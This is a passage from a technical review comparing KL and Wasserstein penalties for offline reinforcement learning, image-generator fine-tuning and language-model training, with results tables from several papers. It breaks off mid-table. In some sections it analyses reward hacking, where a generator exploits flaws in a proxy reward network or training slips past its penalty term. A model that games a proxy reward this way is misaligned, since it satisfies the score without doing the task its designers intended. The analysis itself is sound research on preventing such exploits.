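The dual form suggests how this could happen. W1 is the largest gap that any permitted g can produce, so a discriminator that obeys the slope limit but hasn't found the best g underestimates the distance. Because the policy trains against these underestimates, the discriminator becomes a second proxy, and an action can now score well because the critic overrates it or because the discriminator penalizes it too little. Omura and colleagues also point to similar results in an earlier study that used discriminators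 with divergences from the family that includes KL, so the problem isn't specific to Wasserstein.

Their comparison with Q-DOT can't resolve the question because several things change at once. Q-DOT uses squared W2, whose penalty per unit of distance rises with distance, and its final policy is trained to imitate moved actions rather than to maximize the critic's value directly. A W1 method with no discriminator is more informative.

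*When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) limits the W1 distance between a policy's actions and the dataset's, although it doesn't describe its method that way. The method, DOGE, uses ordinary regression to train a network that predicts the average distance between a given action and the dataset's actions in the same state. Because DOGE's policy is deterministic, this average distance is exactly W1 for the policy's action. DOGE limits the policy's average distance to about the average distance between the dataset's own actions.

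On the same nine locomotion tasks, DOGE's scores total 728.8, and it scored 102.7 on the mixed Hopper dataset. DOGE uses a different critic from the adversarial method and sets β differently, so this isn't a controlled test either. But it shows that W1 itself does not prevent good results on this data, including the datasets where the adversarial version did worst.

### Penalties for policies that generate actions from noise

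Penalizing the squared distance to the dataset's actions pulls a deterministic policy towards their average. In the earlier car example, that average action would drive the car into the obstacle. Park and colleagues' Flow Q-Learning (FQL) avoids this by letting the policy keep several separate kinds of action.

FQL first trains a flow policy, purely by imitation, to turn random noise z into an action in ten steps. A second policy, which produces an action from the same z in one step, is trained to maximise the critic's value minus β times the squared distance between the two actions. Like the penalty in the ReinFlow experiment, this average squared distance is an upper bound on squared W2, so it is at least as strict as penalising squared W2 itself.

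Park and colleagues tested FQL on 18 tasks from D4RL and 55 from OGBench, a newer benchmark in which robots navigate mazes and move objects. They describe D4RL's standard tasks as saturated by 2025, which is another reason not to read much into small gains there. The OGBench data come from robots doing random tasks, so imitation almost never succeeds. Average success rates over the 50 OGBench tasks that don't use images were:

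| Method | How it improves on imitation | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | It does not | 3 |
| FAWAC | Reweights dataset actions by advantage | 16 |
| FBRAC | Trains the multi-step flow policy directly on the critic | 29 |
| IFQL | Samples 32 or more imitated actions and takes the best | 30 |
| ReBRAC | Penalises squared distance from dataset actions | 31 |
| FQL | Penalises squared distance between actions with the same noise | 44 |

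Park and colleagues attribute the gap between FAWAC's 16 and FQL's 44 to FAWAC's reweighting. Reweighting learns mostly from the few actions with large weights, and they consider it one of the least effective ways to turn a critic into a policy, whatever the penalty. The gap could also reflect an advantage of W2 over KL, since FAWAC's reweighting follows the KL optimum's formula and the two methods share an architecture and code. But FBRAC, which shares the same code, reaches 29 without reweighting or FQL's W2 bound.

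IFQL shows how well a policy can perform without leaving the imitation policy's support. It chooses the best of 32 samples from that policy, which can raise an action's probability at most 32-fold, so the KL divergence between the two is at most log 32, or about 3.5 nats. IFQL beat FQL on the larger humanoid maze (11% to 4%) and on the harder puzzle (25% to 17%), but FQL did much better on a task where a four-legged robot dribbles a ball (60% to 33%). The two methods also learn their values differently, so these gaps can't be attributed solely to whether a policy can take actions outside the support.

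FQL and ReBRAC, a successor to TD3+BC, both use squared distance, so FQL's advantage over ReBRAC can't come from replacing KL with it. The advantage was clearest on tasks with several very different good actions, such as moving two cubes, where FQL succeeded 29% of the time and ReBRAC 12%. ReBRAC was better in the largest ant maze, with 26% to FQL's 9%.

The penalty weight, β, was FQL's most important setting. Park and colleagues searched from 3 to 1,000 on most tasks and from 1,000 to 30,000 on a group of robot-hand tasks with much larger returns. They chose a value for each environment, and the right value depended on how poor the behaviour in the dataset was. Part of this spread reflects the scale of the rewards, since multiplying all rewards by ten requires a β ten times as large for the same policy. They recommend dividing the critic's values by their typical size, which narrows the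 search but doesn't show how far the critic can be trusted.

### What Flow Anchoring adds

*Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces FAN, a method whose penalty takes less computation. FQL has to run all ten steps of the flow policy to get each comparison action. FAN instead picks a random point on the straight line from the noise to the policy's action and checks whether the flow policy would move from there in the same direction and at the same speed. The penalty is the squared mismatch, which takes only one step of the flow to compute.

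Squared W2 is provably at most e^(2L) times the average mismatch, where L is the maximum change in the flow's velocity per unit of distance. The penalty is therefore a valid way to control W2, but the bound can be loose. With L = 2, the factor is about 55, so a mismatch of 0.01 guarantees only that squared W2 is below 0.55. For a large neural network, L may be much higher.

FAN also subtracts the mismatch from the critic's targets, so an action loses value if it leads to states where the policy departs from the data. The penalty therefore covers later departures as well as the current one. FAN's critic takes random noise as an extra input, learns a range of possible returns, and favours the upper part of that range. Favouring high estimates seems risky when a critic overrates actions, and performance fell when Lee and colleagues set this preference close to its maximum.

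FAN solved one set of puzzles 100% of the time, compared with 30% for FQL, and raised success on a harder set from 17% to 42%. Both scored 60% on the ball-dribbling task, and on D4RL's mazes FAN scored 76 and FQL 79. FAN also changed the critic, so Lee and colleagues compared three penalties with FAN's critic held fixed. FAN's penalty was best or within 5% of the best on four of five tasks. In that comparison, FQL's penalty applied only to the policy, while FAN's also applied to the critic, so the gain may come from penalizing the critic and not from using a measure of mismatch that takes less compute.

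The FQL and FAN results show that policies trained against a learned critic under W2-type penalties can do very well when β is well tuned. They are much weaker evidence that replacing KL was the reason, because neither method was run with an otherwise identical KL penalty. Success rates also don't measure how many of a policy's actions were outside the support.

### How far beyond the data can a critic be trusted?

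A finite penalty makes most sense if the critic is fairly accurate just outside the data and gets worse further away. Li and colleagues tested this on a simple walk along a line from −10 to 10, with more reward closer to 10. They trained critics on differently shaped datasets and compared the learned values with the true ones. Errors were usually low inside the *convex hull* of the data (the region that its points enclose) and just beyond its edge, but the critics did poorly further out.

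They also prove, for an idealised type of very wide network, a limit on how much the critic's value at a new point can differ from its value at the nearest data point. The limit grows roughly with the square root of the distance between the points when the distance is short, and with the distance itself when it is long. This bounds the critic's error only if the true value also changes slowly.

An action inside the convex hull of the data can still be unsafe when a small change in action has a large effect. In the car example, driving straight ahead lies between steering left and steering right. A critic that interpolates smoothly would give it about the same value as those two safe actions, even though the car would hit the obstacle.

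Mao and colleagues analyse a single training update. When the critic updates its value for a dataset action, its value for a nearby action changes almost as if that action had also been in the data, with an error proportional to the distance between the two. Their method, DMG, relies on this when it computes the critic's targets, which average the value of the best action close to the data, with weight λ, and the value of the best action in the data, with weight 1 − λ.

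They show that the resulting overestimate, compared with learning from dataset actions alone, is at most

λ · ε · K · γ/(1 − γ)

where ε is the largest permitted distance from a dataset action, K is the most the critic's value can change per unit of distance, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose ε = 0.1, K = 10 and γ = 0.99. A single move beyond the data can then change the value by at most 1. With λ = 1, repeated updates can build this up to 99, while λ = 0.25 keeps it below 25. So even short moves can do a lot of damage when the critic keeps learning from its own estimates.

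The experiments support using actions slightly outside the dataset. On 15 locomotion tasks, DMG scored 1,182.8 in total, compared with 1,033.1 for IQL, which uses only dataset actions. The gain was 56 points on the three datasets of mediocre behaviour and 8 on the three expert datasets, as one would expect if new actions help most where the data lack good ones. Adding DMG to two other methods that learn only from dataset actions also raised their totals over nine tasks, from 725.3 to 792.7 and from 747.5 to 804.2.

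As Mao and colleagues raised λ, the critic's value estimates rose, and in several runs they diverged. Weakening the penalty on the policy also inflated the estimates. Moderate settings of λ and the penalty strength gave the best returns.

Li and colleagues tested more directly whether a policy can perform well where data is missing. They deleted two small areas of the AntMaze data on the main routes to the goal, both close to the remaining trajectories. IQL's scores dropped sharply, while DOGE stayed competitive. TD3+BC had already scored 0 on these mazes with the full data, while DOGE had scored between 36 and 81. TD3+BC's penalty is a squared W2 for a deterministic policy, so a finite penalty alone is not enough to solve these tasks. The gap between these two Wasserstein methods is bigger than any gap between KL and Wasserstein in the 2019 comparison.

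A policy can also learn to use nearby actions without a Wasserstein penalty. DMG penalises the KL divergence from a reweighted behaviour policy to the trained policy. This is the opposite direction from the usual KL penalty, and it permits new actions. On the nine locomotion tasks that these papers share, DMG's scores total 806.8, compared with 728.8 for DOGE and 712.4 for Q-DOT. The ranking is only suggestive because the methods were tuned and run separately in each paper.

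DMG's theory also assumes that *every* action stays within ε of a dataset action, which a Wasserstein penalty doesn't guarantee. A Wasserstein distance limits only the average movement, so the policy can still occasionally take actions far from the data, where the critic is least reliable.

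## Do image generators gain or lose when outputs leave the support?

An image generator has more freedom than a robot to produce outputs its reference policy never would, and people can look at the results. The reference policy is the pretrained generator, and the proxy reward is usually a network that predicts which images people prefer.

Many recent image generators are flow models, like the flow policies used for robots. A flow model starts from an array of normally distributed noise. A network gives a *velocity*, the direction and speed at which each value in the array should change, and following it from time 0 to time 1 turns the noise into an image. To train the network, developers pair noise with real images, pick points on the straight line between the two, and fit the velocity to the line's direction. Following the velocity accurately can take hundreds of network evaluations. A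 *flow map* is a network that jumps from one time to a later one in a single evaluation, so it can make an image in one to four steps.

In a flow model, each noise sample leads to exactly one image, and a small change in the velocity moves that image a little, so transport is a natural way to measure the change. KL is hard to compute for a flow because finding an image's density requires tracking how much the flow stretches or squeezes space along the whole path. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025) chose W2 largely for this reason in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*. Methods with a KL penalty usually add noise at every step to turn the flow into a diffusion process, for which KL is easy to compute, and convert the model back into a flow afterwards.

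A flow model gives positive density to every image, because the noise can take any value and the flow is smooth and reversible. As with softmax, leaving the support therefore means producing images to which the reference gives almost no density.

### A transport cost built from the generator's own motion

A plain squared W2 penalty has a practical drawback. Its best policy moves finished images, so it would have to run as a second stage after the generator. Mammadov and colleagues measure the cost from the noise instead. In their method, Wasserstein-Tilted Flow Maps (WTF), the ground cost between noise x and image y is

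c(x, y) = the minimum, over paths from x to y, of ½ ∫ |path's velocity − reference velocity|² dt

The penalty is zero for the image that the reference would have made from the noise sample x. For any other image, the penalty is the least steering needed to reach it from x. If the reference velocity were zero everywhere, this would be half the squared distance between x and the image. The best policy follows the per-output rule derived earlier, with noise samples as the starting points.

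WTF's penalty is closely related to KL. If the sampler adds a little random noise at every step, the KL between the trained and reference paths is proportional to the squared change in velocity divided by the noise variance. This KL becomes infinite as the noise vanishes, but multiplying it by the variance keeps it finite, and the limit is WTF's penalty.

A simple case shows how the cost treats unlikely outputs. Suppose the reference is normal with standard deviation σ, and training used the straight lines described above. Steering an output a distance d from where it would have landed then costs d²/(πσ). If the reward rises by 1 per unit of distance and β = 1, the best policies shift the mean by these amounts (the KL and squared W2 columns use the formulas given earlier):

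| Reference's standard deviation | KL | WTF | Squared W2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.57 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.016 | 0.5 |

WTF restrains movement in directions where the reference's outputs barely vary, though less than KL does. The flow compresses both the noise and any early steering into a narrow range in these directions, so only late steering has much effect. If the outputs did not vary at all in some direction (σ = 0), the penalty for moving in it would be infinite, as it is under KL. WTF's penalty for leaving the support is therefore finite only because the reference's density never quite reaches zero.

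### Moving the reward peak away from the reference

Mammadov and colleagues compare the two best policies in one dimension, where they can calculate both without training anything. The reference is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward is a bell-shaped bump of height 1 and width 2.25, centred at a distance K from the reference's mean. With β = 1/7, the average rewards are:

| Policy | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 |
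|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.657 | 0.435 | 0.244 | 0.116 |
| KL optimum | 0.878 | 0.763 | 0.569 | 0.297 |
| WTF optimum | 0.946 | 0.884 | 0.768 | 0.553 |

WTF's lead grows from 0.068 to 0.256 as the peak moves into regions where the reference has little density. At K = 5, an output that would have landed at 0 moves to about 2.9, while one that would have landed at −1 moves to about −0.2. Roughly a fifth of the outputs start so far from the peak that moving there would add more Wasserstein penalty than reward.

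The same β doesn't mean the same penalty strength, though, because β multiplies nats in one objective and steering in the other. At K = 5, the KL optimum also reaches 0.553 if β falls from 0.14 to about 0.09. The comparison therefore shows that a β that works well for a nearby peak gives up much more reward under KL when the peak is far away, not that KL can't reach these rewards. The reward in this test is also correct by construction, so there are no exploits to find.

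### What KL cannot change

Mammadov and colleagues also prove that some distributions can't be reached with a KL penalty, whatever the value of β. If images a and b have the same reward, the KL optimum multiplies both densities by the same factor, exp(r/β), so their ratio stays as it was in the reference. A Wasserstein penalty allows the ratio to change. Suppose the reference gives a and b probability 0.4 each, and gives the remaining 0.2 to a lower-reward image close to a. The Wasserstein optimum can move that 0.2 to a, making the ratio 3 to 2, while the KL optimum would keep a and b equally likely.

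The KL optimum keeps the reference's ratio between outputs with equal reward. This is a limitation when the reward is correct, but it is also a safeguard when the reward is flawed. Suppose a is a good photograph and b is an exploit with the same score, and the reference produces b a million times less often. The KL optimum keeps that ratio even for a tiny β, so b has to score higher than a to become common relative to it. Under a transport cost, b can become common with the same score if it is easier to reach than a from enough of the noise samples.

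### WTF on real images

In the image experiments, Mammadov and colleagues used HPSv2, a network that predicts human preferences, as the training reward. They also scored the images with two similar networks, PickScore and ImageReward, which they did not use in training. None of these is the true reward, but a method that exploits mistakes specific to HPSv2 should gain less on the other two. They measured diversity as the average squared distance between images of the same class or prompt, using features from a network called DreamSim, so it is zero when all the images are identical.

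The first test used ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Adjoint Matching is a KL method, and MFM and VFM are other ways to fine-tune with flow maps.

| Method | Network evaluations | HPSv2 | PickScore | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 0.214 | 19.21 | −0.271 | 0.790 |
| Reference | 250 | 0.218 | 19.45 | −0.252 | 0.841 |
| Adjoint Matching | 250 | 0.243 | 20.26 | 0.005 | 0.453 |
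| MFM | 250 | 0.291 | 19.83 | 0.544 | 0.379 |
| VFM | 1 | 0.307 | 20.91 | 0.860 | 0.482 |
| WTF | 1 | 0.319 | 20.24 | 0.612 | 0.482 |
| WTF | 250 | 0.330 | 20.45 | 0.718 | 0.460 |

WTF has the highest HPSv2 score, but VFM beats it on both rewards that neither method trained on. The same holds when both methods use a single evaluation, where their diversity is equal. This is consistent with part of WTF's HPSv2 lead coming from errors in the HPSv2 network, but doesn't prove it, because the three networks also reward different image qualities. All three scores are far above the reference's, so most of the gain probably isn't specific to HPSv2.

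Every method loses a lot of diversity. With 250 evaluations, WTF's diversity is 45% below the reference's, and a second measure, based on the CLIP network, falls by 48%. Moving images individually does not guarantee variety, because many noise samples can move towards similar images.

WTF did better on text-to-image generation. These are the results with 50 evaluations:

| Method | HPSv2 | PickScore | ImageReward | Diversity |
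|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.274 | 21.58 | 0.997 | 0.281 |
| Adjoint Matching | 0.357 | 22.75 | 1.380 | 0.210 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.303 | 22.06 | 1.210 | 0.250 |
| WTF | 0.398 | 22.87 | 1.416 | 0.217 |

WTF scored highest on all three rewards, but its outputs were 23% less diverse than the reference's. Adjoint Matching reduced diversity by 25%. Flow-GRPO, which also has a KL penalty, reduced it by 11% but improved the rewards least. With only four evaluations, WTF scored 0.401 on HPSv2, but its diversity was 41% below the reference's with the same number of evaluations. In a separate set of runs, making the reward four times as strong raised WTF's HPSv2 by 0.023 and lowered its diversity by 0.022.

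These tables don't isolate the penalty's effect, because the algorithms differ too. WTF follows the reward network's gradient and uses the flow map to jump straight to the finished image. Flow-GRPO uses only the network's scores, and Adjoint Matching simulates 40 noisy steps. The learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of trainable parameters also differ. WTF matched Adjoint Matching's best HPSv2 with 47 times less compute and Flow-GRPO's with 280 times less, but the flow map's jumps could account for much of the difference. A proper test would put a KL penalty into the same algorithm and compare the two penalties at several values of β.

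The large experiments also depart from the theory by leaving the flow map's *Jacobian* out of the gradient. The exact gradient includes this term, which describes how a small change partway through generation affects the finished image. Mammadov and colleagues omitted it because training worked better without it. In a matched comparison, the omission raised HPSv2 from 0.377 to 0.395 and diversity from 0.163 to 0.195. The shifts calculated above for a normal reference therefore describe WTF's objective, and the trained image models may behave differently.

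Training bypassed the penalty in an earlier version of the algorithm, which computed the reward from the flow map's long jumps but the penalty from the velocity at single moments. The jumps' reward improved while the velocity stayed almost unchanged, so the penalty remained small. The final algorithm trains the velocity directly on the gradient of the reward minus the remaining steering cost, then trains the jumps to agree with the velocity.

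### Brighter digits or grey backgrounds?

Beyler and Bach give a simple example of how a plain W2 penalty could go wrong. A model generates handwritten digits, white on black, and the reward is the average brightness of the 784 pixels. The designers want brighter strokes, but the reward rises equally fast for every pixel, so the squared W2 optimum brightens them all by 1/(1,568β) and the black background turns grey.

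Raising the average brightness from 0.14 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, would require every pixel to gain 0.04 (ignoring pixels that are already white). This needs a β of about 0.016. Each image moves only a short distance but gets a uniformly grey background, which the training images never have. This exploit lies just outside the support, where a Wasserstein penalty is weakest.

Beyler and Bach only argue this case. Their experiments did not include a Wasserstein penalty, but they did measure the corresponding problem with KL, which keeps backgrounds black but can shift probability from one digit to another. They fine-tuned a digit generator with Adjoint Matching and with their own weighted version of it:

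| Generator | Average brightness | Zeros (%) | Ones (%) | Rarest digit ÷ commonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.140 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 0.83 |
| Adjoint Matching | 0.176 | 18.0 | 3.4 | 0.19 |
| Weighted Adjoint Matching | 0.180 | 10.5 | 9.1 | 0.64 |

A 0 has more bright pixels than a 1, so part of the KL method's extra brightness came from drawing more 0s. Rewarding darkness instead raised the share of 1s from about 10% to nearly 20%. The reward is poorly suited to comparing different digits, since even a dark 8 can score higher than a bright 1.

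The weighted version still uses KL, but penalizes changes early in generation much more heavily. Flow and diffusion models determine coarse features first, such as which digit to draw, and details later. In an experiment with four clusters of points, keeping the model near the reference for the first 60% of the process preserved the balance between left and right but not between top and bottom. The clusters were further apart horizontally, so the model determined whether a point would be on the left or right earlier. Extending the restriction to 70% preserved both balances. If distant kinds of output separate early enough in generation, designers can therefore limit jumps between them while keeping KL's protection against unrealistic outputs.

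Nobody has reported running WTF on this problem. Backgrounds in the reference's images hardly vary, so WTF should penalize greying them more than plain W2 does. But WTF penalizes steering equally at every moment, as ordinary Adjoint Matching does. If the noise lies near the boundary between two digits, a small early push could change which digit appears, so WTF may also disturb the balance of digits.

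### Are the earlier W2 penalties really KL?

ORW-CFM-W2, by Fan, Shen and colleagues, came before WTF. In each round, the current model generates images, and the method retrains the velocity on them, weighting higher-reward images more heavily. The penalty is β times the average squared difference between the trained and reference velocities. As with Flow Anchoring for robots, this average gives an upper bound on squared W2 that may be very loose.

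Without the Wasserstein penalty, repeated rounds of training provably make the model collapse onto the single highest-scoring image. Each round multiplies an image's probability by its weight. If the weight is exp(r), a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an image's relative probability by about 22,000 after 100 rounds. In experiments on Stable Diffusion 3, a text-to-image model, the paper's method and two others produced nearly identical images when trained to match a prompt without the penalty. Adding the penalty to each method prevented this. The comparisons are useful because only the penalty changed within each pair, but none of them used KL instead.

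With the penalty, their theorem gives the distribution after N rounds as

π(x) proportional to π_ref(x) · exp(N · τ · r(x) − accumulated penalty for x)

where τ sets how strongly the reward affects the weights. This still reweights the reference, as the KL optimum does. Although its name includes W2, the method does not, in theory, move probability to new outputs.

Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, use the same squared velocity difference as a stand-in for KL. If the sampler adds Gaussian noise at each step, this difference, weighted suitably over time, equals the KL between the two models' paths, which is at least as large as the KL between their images. Without that noise, the difference bounds W2 from above. As with TD3+BC, readers can't tell which outputs a method allows just from whether its penalty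 is called KL or Wasserstein.

Passaro and colleagues also object that this penalty can discourage changes to the path that don't affect the final images. They keep it but add a term that either compares the generated images directly with the reference's or rewards diversity among the generated images. At matched reward, diversity was up to 29% higher than with KL-penalised baselines. In their theory, the best policy still reweights the reference, so a generator can keep more variety without producing outputs outside the support.

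Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, vary the penalty weight from image to image. Their method, ADRPO, replaces β with β₀ − A, where A is the image's reward minus the average for its prompt. In their image experiments, β₀ is 1 and A is capped at 1 in either direction, so the weight ranges from 0 to 2. They trained Stable Diffusion 3 on a CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt:

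| Method | CLIP score | Diversity | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 29.27 | 5.08 | 5.53 | 0.97 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 31.30 | 4.78 | 5.82 | 1.48 |
| ORW-CFM-W2 | 31.42 | 3.86 | 5.29 | 1.22 |
| ADRPO | 32.97 | 5.13 | 6.27 | 1.61 |

With a fixed penalty weight, ORW-CFM-W2 lost 24% of the reference's diversity, and its images tended to follow a template. Its aesthetic score fell below the reference's while its CLIP score rose, which suggests some reward hacking. ADRPO improved all three quality scores and kept about the same diversity as the reference. Its diversity estimate has a standard error of 0.47, so its small lead in diversity over direct preference optimisation is weak evidence of a real difference.

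We can't attribute all of ADRPO's gains to its adaptive penalty, because ADRPO also changes how the model learns from rewards. ORW-CFM-W2 only gives bad images less weight, while ADRPO pushes the model away from them. The adaptive rule also doesn't depend on Wasserstein distance. A model trained with an adaptive KL penalty answered 76.0% of questions about audio correctly, compared with 74.2% with a fixed KL penalty.

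Fan, Wei and colleagues say ADRPO protects against reward hacking, and the scores outside training support this for the rewards they tested. But the rule relaxes the penalty whenever the proxy reward is high, whether or not the image is good. An exploit that scores at least 1 above its prompt's average gets no penalty, however far it is from anything the reference would produce.

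## Does the support constraint disappear in language models?

Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so the KL penalty on text that the reference policy would almost never write is very large but finite. Na and colleagues presented Wasserstein Policy Regularization (WPR), the method behind the "cat", "kitten" and "table" example, at ICLR 2026. It replaces KL with a penalty that depends on how similar tokens are. In principle, the policy could then learn good wordings that the reference almost never uses. But WPR relies on approximations to run fast enough, and these bring back part of the constraint.

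### From a distance to a penalty for each token

WPR compares the two policies' distributions over the next token at each position in a reply written by the trained policy, given the text so far. The penalty is β times the entropic Wasserstein distance between these distributions, summed over positions. The ground cost is the straight-line distance between two tokens' *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens in a language model. Na and colleagues take the embeddings from the reference policy and keep them fixed.

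Reinforcement learning needs a penalty for the one token that the policy wrote, whereas a Wasserstein distance describes two whole distributions. The link comes from the constraints on the coupling. For each token x, the coupling γ must add up to π(x), and for each token y it must add up to π_ref(y). Attach a multiplier φ(x) to each constraint of the first kind and ψ(y) to each of the second. The quantity to minimise over γ is then

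Σ γ(x, y) · [c(x, y) + (1/λ)(log γ(x, y) − 1) − φ(x) − ψ(y)] + Σ φ(x)·π(x) + Σ ψ(y)·π_ref(y)

Setting the derivative with respect to γ(x, y) to zero gives

γ(x, y) = exp(λφ(x)) · exp(−λ·c(x, y)) · exp(λψ(y))

If u(x) is the first factor and v(y) the last, then φ(x) = (1/λ) · log u(x). Up to a constant that is the same for every x, this multiplier is the rate at which the distance grows as the trained policy shifts probability to x, so WPR subtracts β·φ(x) from the reward whenever the policy generates x.

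The paper's Proposition 1 and its algorithm both put a minus sign in front of (1/λ) · log u, which contradicts the paper's proof, where u is defined as exp(λφ). A small example shows that the sign should be plus. Suppose the reference gives "cat" 0.9 and "table" 0.1, the trained policy gives each 0.5, and the two words are a distance of 1 apart. At λ = 10, the plus sign makes the penalty for "table" 0.978 higher than the penalty for "cat", close to the distance between them. The minus sign would instead make the reward for "table" 0.978β higher than for "cat". In the experiments, the WPR penalty had a correlation of 0.917 with the KL penalty, which would be strange if the code had the wrong sign, so the mistake is probably only in the text.

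To find u and v, WPR uses the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm. Write K(x, y) for exp(−λ·c(x, y)), and start with every v(y) equal to 1. Each pass has two steps:

1. Set u(x) to π(x) divided by the sum over y of K(x, y)·v(y).
2. Set v(y) to π_ref(y) divided by the sum over x of K(x, y)·u(x).

Na and colleagues use at most 10 passes for summaries and 50 for dialogue. They first tried estimating the distance with a trained critic network, as adversarial methods in offline reinforcement learning do, but found the penalty too weak.

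### Which tokens can the policy still reach?

Gemma, the language model in the main experiments, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so a full table of distances would have about 65 billion entries. WPR therefore keeps only each token's 512 nearest neighbours and sets K to zero for all other pairs, which is equivalent to giving them an infinite ground cost. It also mirrors the lists, so probability can move both ways between "kitten" and "cat" even if only one is on the other's original list. On average, a token can exchange probability with between 512 and 1,024 others, which is less than half a percent of the vocabulary.

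Inside the reference policy's support, the truncated Wasserstein penalty can be stricter than the KL penalty it replaces. A coupling moves probability in a single step, so it can't get from "cat" to "table" through a chain of neighbours. For the distance to stay finite, the trained policy's total probability on any group of tokens can't exceed the reference's total on those tokens and their neighbours. Suppose the reference gives "cat" 0.9 and "table" 0.1, and neither is in the other's list. A trained policy that gives each 0.5 has a KL divergence of only 0.51 nats, but its truncated Wasserstein distance is infinite.

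In the second approximation, WPR keeps only the 128 most likely tokens under each policy, plus the sampled token, and assigns all remaining probability to a single dummy token. The effect depends on the ground cost between the dummy token and real tokens, which Na and colleagues don't state.

If that cost is infinite, the leftover probability has to be equal under the two policies, which almost never happens. If it is finite, probability can also move from the dummy to a token outside the neighbour lists, but only up to the leftover amount. Suppose the reference gives "cat" 0.90, its next 127 tokens 0.08 in total, and everything else 0.02. The trained policy can raise "kitten" to 0.90 or more by moving probability from its neighbour "cat". But if neither "table" nor any of its neighbours is in the reference's top 128, "table" can get probability only from the leftover, so it can't exceed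 0.02.

Sampling adds a further restriction. During training, the policy draws each token from its own 50 most likely ones. A token ranked 60th may have a low penalty, but the policy never samples it and so never learns what reward it would bring. It can be sampled only after other updates happen to raise it into the top 50.

"Infinite" also means something odd here, because Sinkhorn–Knopp never returns infinity. If a token's only finite-cost move is to stay where it is, working through the two steps shows that after k passes

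φ(x) = (1/λ) · [log π(x) + (k − 1) · log(π(x)/π_ref(x))]

Apart from the small first term, this is the KL penalty's log-ratio multiplied by (k − 1)/λ. So for isolated tokens, the truncated method reduces to a KL penalty whose strength depends on when the algorithm stops.

This could affect far more than the isolated tokens. WPR sets λ to 100, and the average embedding distance among a trained policy's ten likeliest next tokens is about 3.6. If the code uses such distances without rescaling them, K is about 10⁻¹⁵⁶, and ten passes are far too few for moves between tokens to matter. Nearly every token would then follow the formula above. On summaries, where β was 0.05, WPR would amount to a KL penalty with a weight of 0.0045, close to the 0.005 that worked best for the actual KL baseline.

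Two of the paper's findings count against this reading. The isolated-token penalty changes by the same amount at every pass, yet Na and colleagues report that φ stabilizes. They also show a reply in which swapping one token for a similar one raises the KL penalty sharply but barely raises the WPR penalty. Perhaps the code rescales the distances first. Printing a few entries of K from the released code would show whether it does.

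### A sum over tokens is not a distance between texts

Unlike KL divergences, Wasserstein distances at each token don't add up to the distance between whole replies.

Suppose the reference begins with "Yes" 90% of the time and "No" 10% of the time, and follows each with its own fixed explanation of 100 tokens. The trained policy always begins with "No" and then continues as the reference would. If d is the ground cost between "Yes" and "No", the WPR penalty is 0.9d before multiplying by β, ignoring the entropy term. The later tokens add nothing to the penalty because the reference, given "No", would write the same explanation. If the two explanations differ by about d at every position, a Wasserstein distance that compares whole replies and sums these differences is about 91d. The KL divergence is 2.3 nats whether it is summed token by token or computed over whole replies.

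The Lipschitz bound on reward errors requires a distance between whole outputs. In this example, the per-token sum is about a hundred times smaller than that distance, so using it would understate how much reward error a change of answer could introduce.

### Does embedding distance track meaning?

The support constraint disappears only for close neighbours of tokens in the reference policy's support, and not always for those. *LLaCO* (2026) measured the cosine similarity of token embeddings (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions) in eight language models. The average over pairs was between 0.016 and 0.030, though some tokens had a few much closer neighbours. If all embeddings had length 1, two typical tokens would be about 1.4 apart. The ground cost of replacing "cat" can therefore be lower for "kitten" than for "table", but it is probably about the same for "table" and "treaty".

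When all moves have the same cost, the Wasserstein distance is that cost times the total variation. WPR's ground cost therefore makes the penalty roughly a total-variation penalty with lower costs for moves between near neighbours. The cut-off at 512 looks arbitrary, since a token's 512th neighbour may be hardly closer than its 5,000th.

The near neighbours include many harmless swaps. *Representational Capacity* (2026) found clusters of capitalisation and word-form variants. But words that appear in similar contexts are also close together, even if swapping them makes a sentence false. In one of the text models in *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026), the five nearest neighbours of "France" were "Spain", "Italy", "Paris", "Germany" and "French". *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) describes the same problem for opposites,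 which often share a cluster because they concern the same property, such as temperature for "hot" and "cold".

Comparing whole sentences doesn't fully solve this. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) replaced a word with its opposite or added a negation, and the sentence embeddings moved less than the change in meaning would suggest. If "now" is among the neighbours of "not", WPR gives a small penalty for turning "do not take both" into "do now take both". KL doesn't account for meaning either, but it would penalise the change heavily wherever the reference policy gave "not" a very high probability.

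Na and colleagues tested their penalty, WPR, against BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. The correlation (with the penalty's sign flipped) was 0.22 on summaries and 0.17 on dialogue, compared with 0.17 and 0.02 for KL. WPR's correlations are higher, but even 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation. They also found that the most likely next tokens of WPR-trained policies were closer together. This is weaker evidence, because they measured closeness with the same kind of embedding distance that the penalty uses.

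*Latent Adversarial Regularization For Offline Preference Optimization* also starts from the problem that similar tokens don't imply similar meaning. Its method penalises differences between the internal representations of the policy and the reference model instead.

### Does WPR produce better replies?

The main experiments trained Gemma-2B, a model with two billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and to reply in dialogues. Each run used the same reward model and training settings, and only the penalty and its weight changed. Na and colleagues tried eight weights per penalty and reported the best model. GPT-4o then compared replies to 50 random prompts, and they repeated this five times. The table gives win rates against the KL-trained model, with scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation:

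| Penalty | Summaries | Dialogue | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | – | – | 4.00 |
| KL in the opposite direction | 0.040 | 0.564 | 4.25 |
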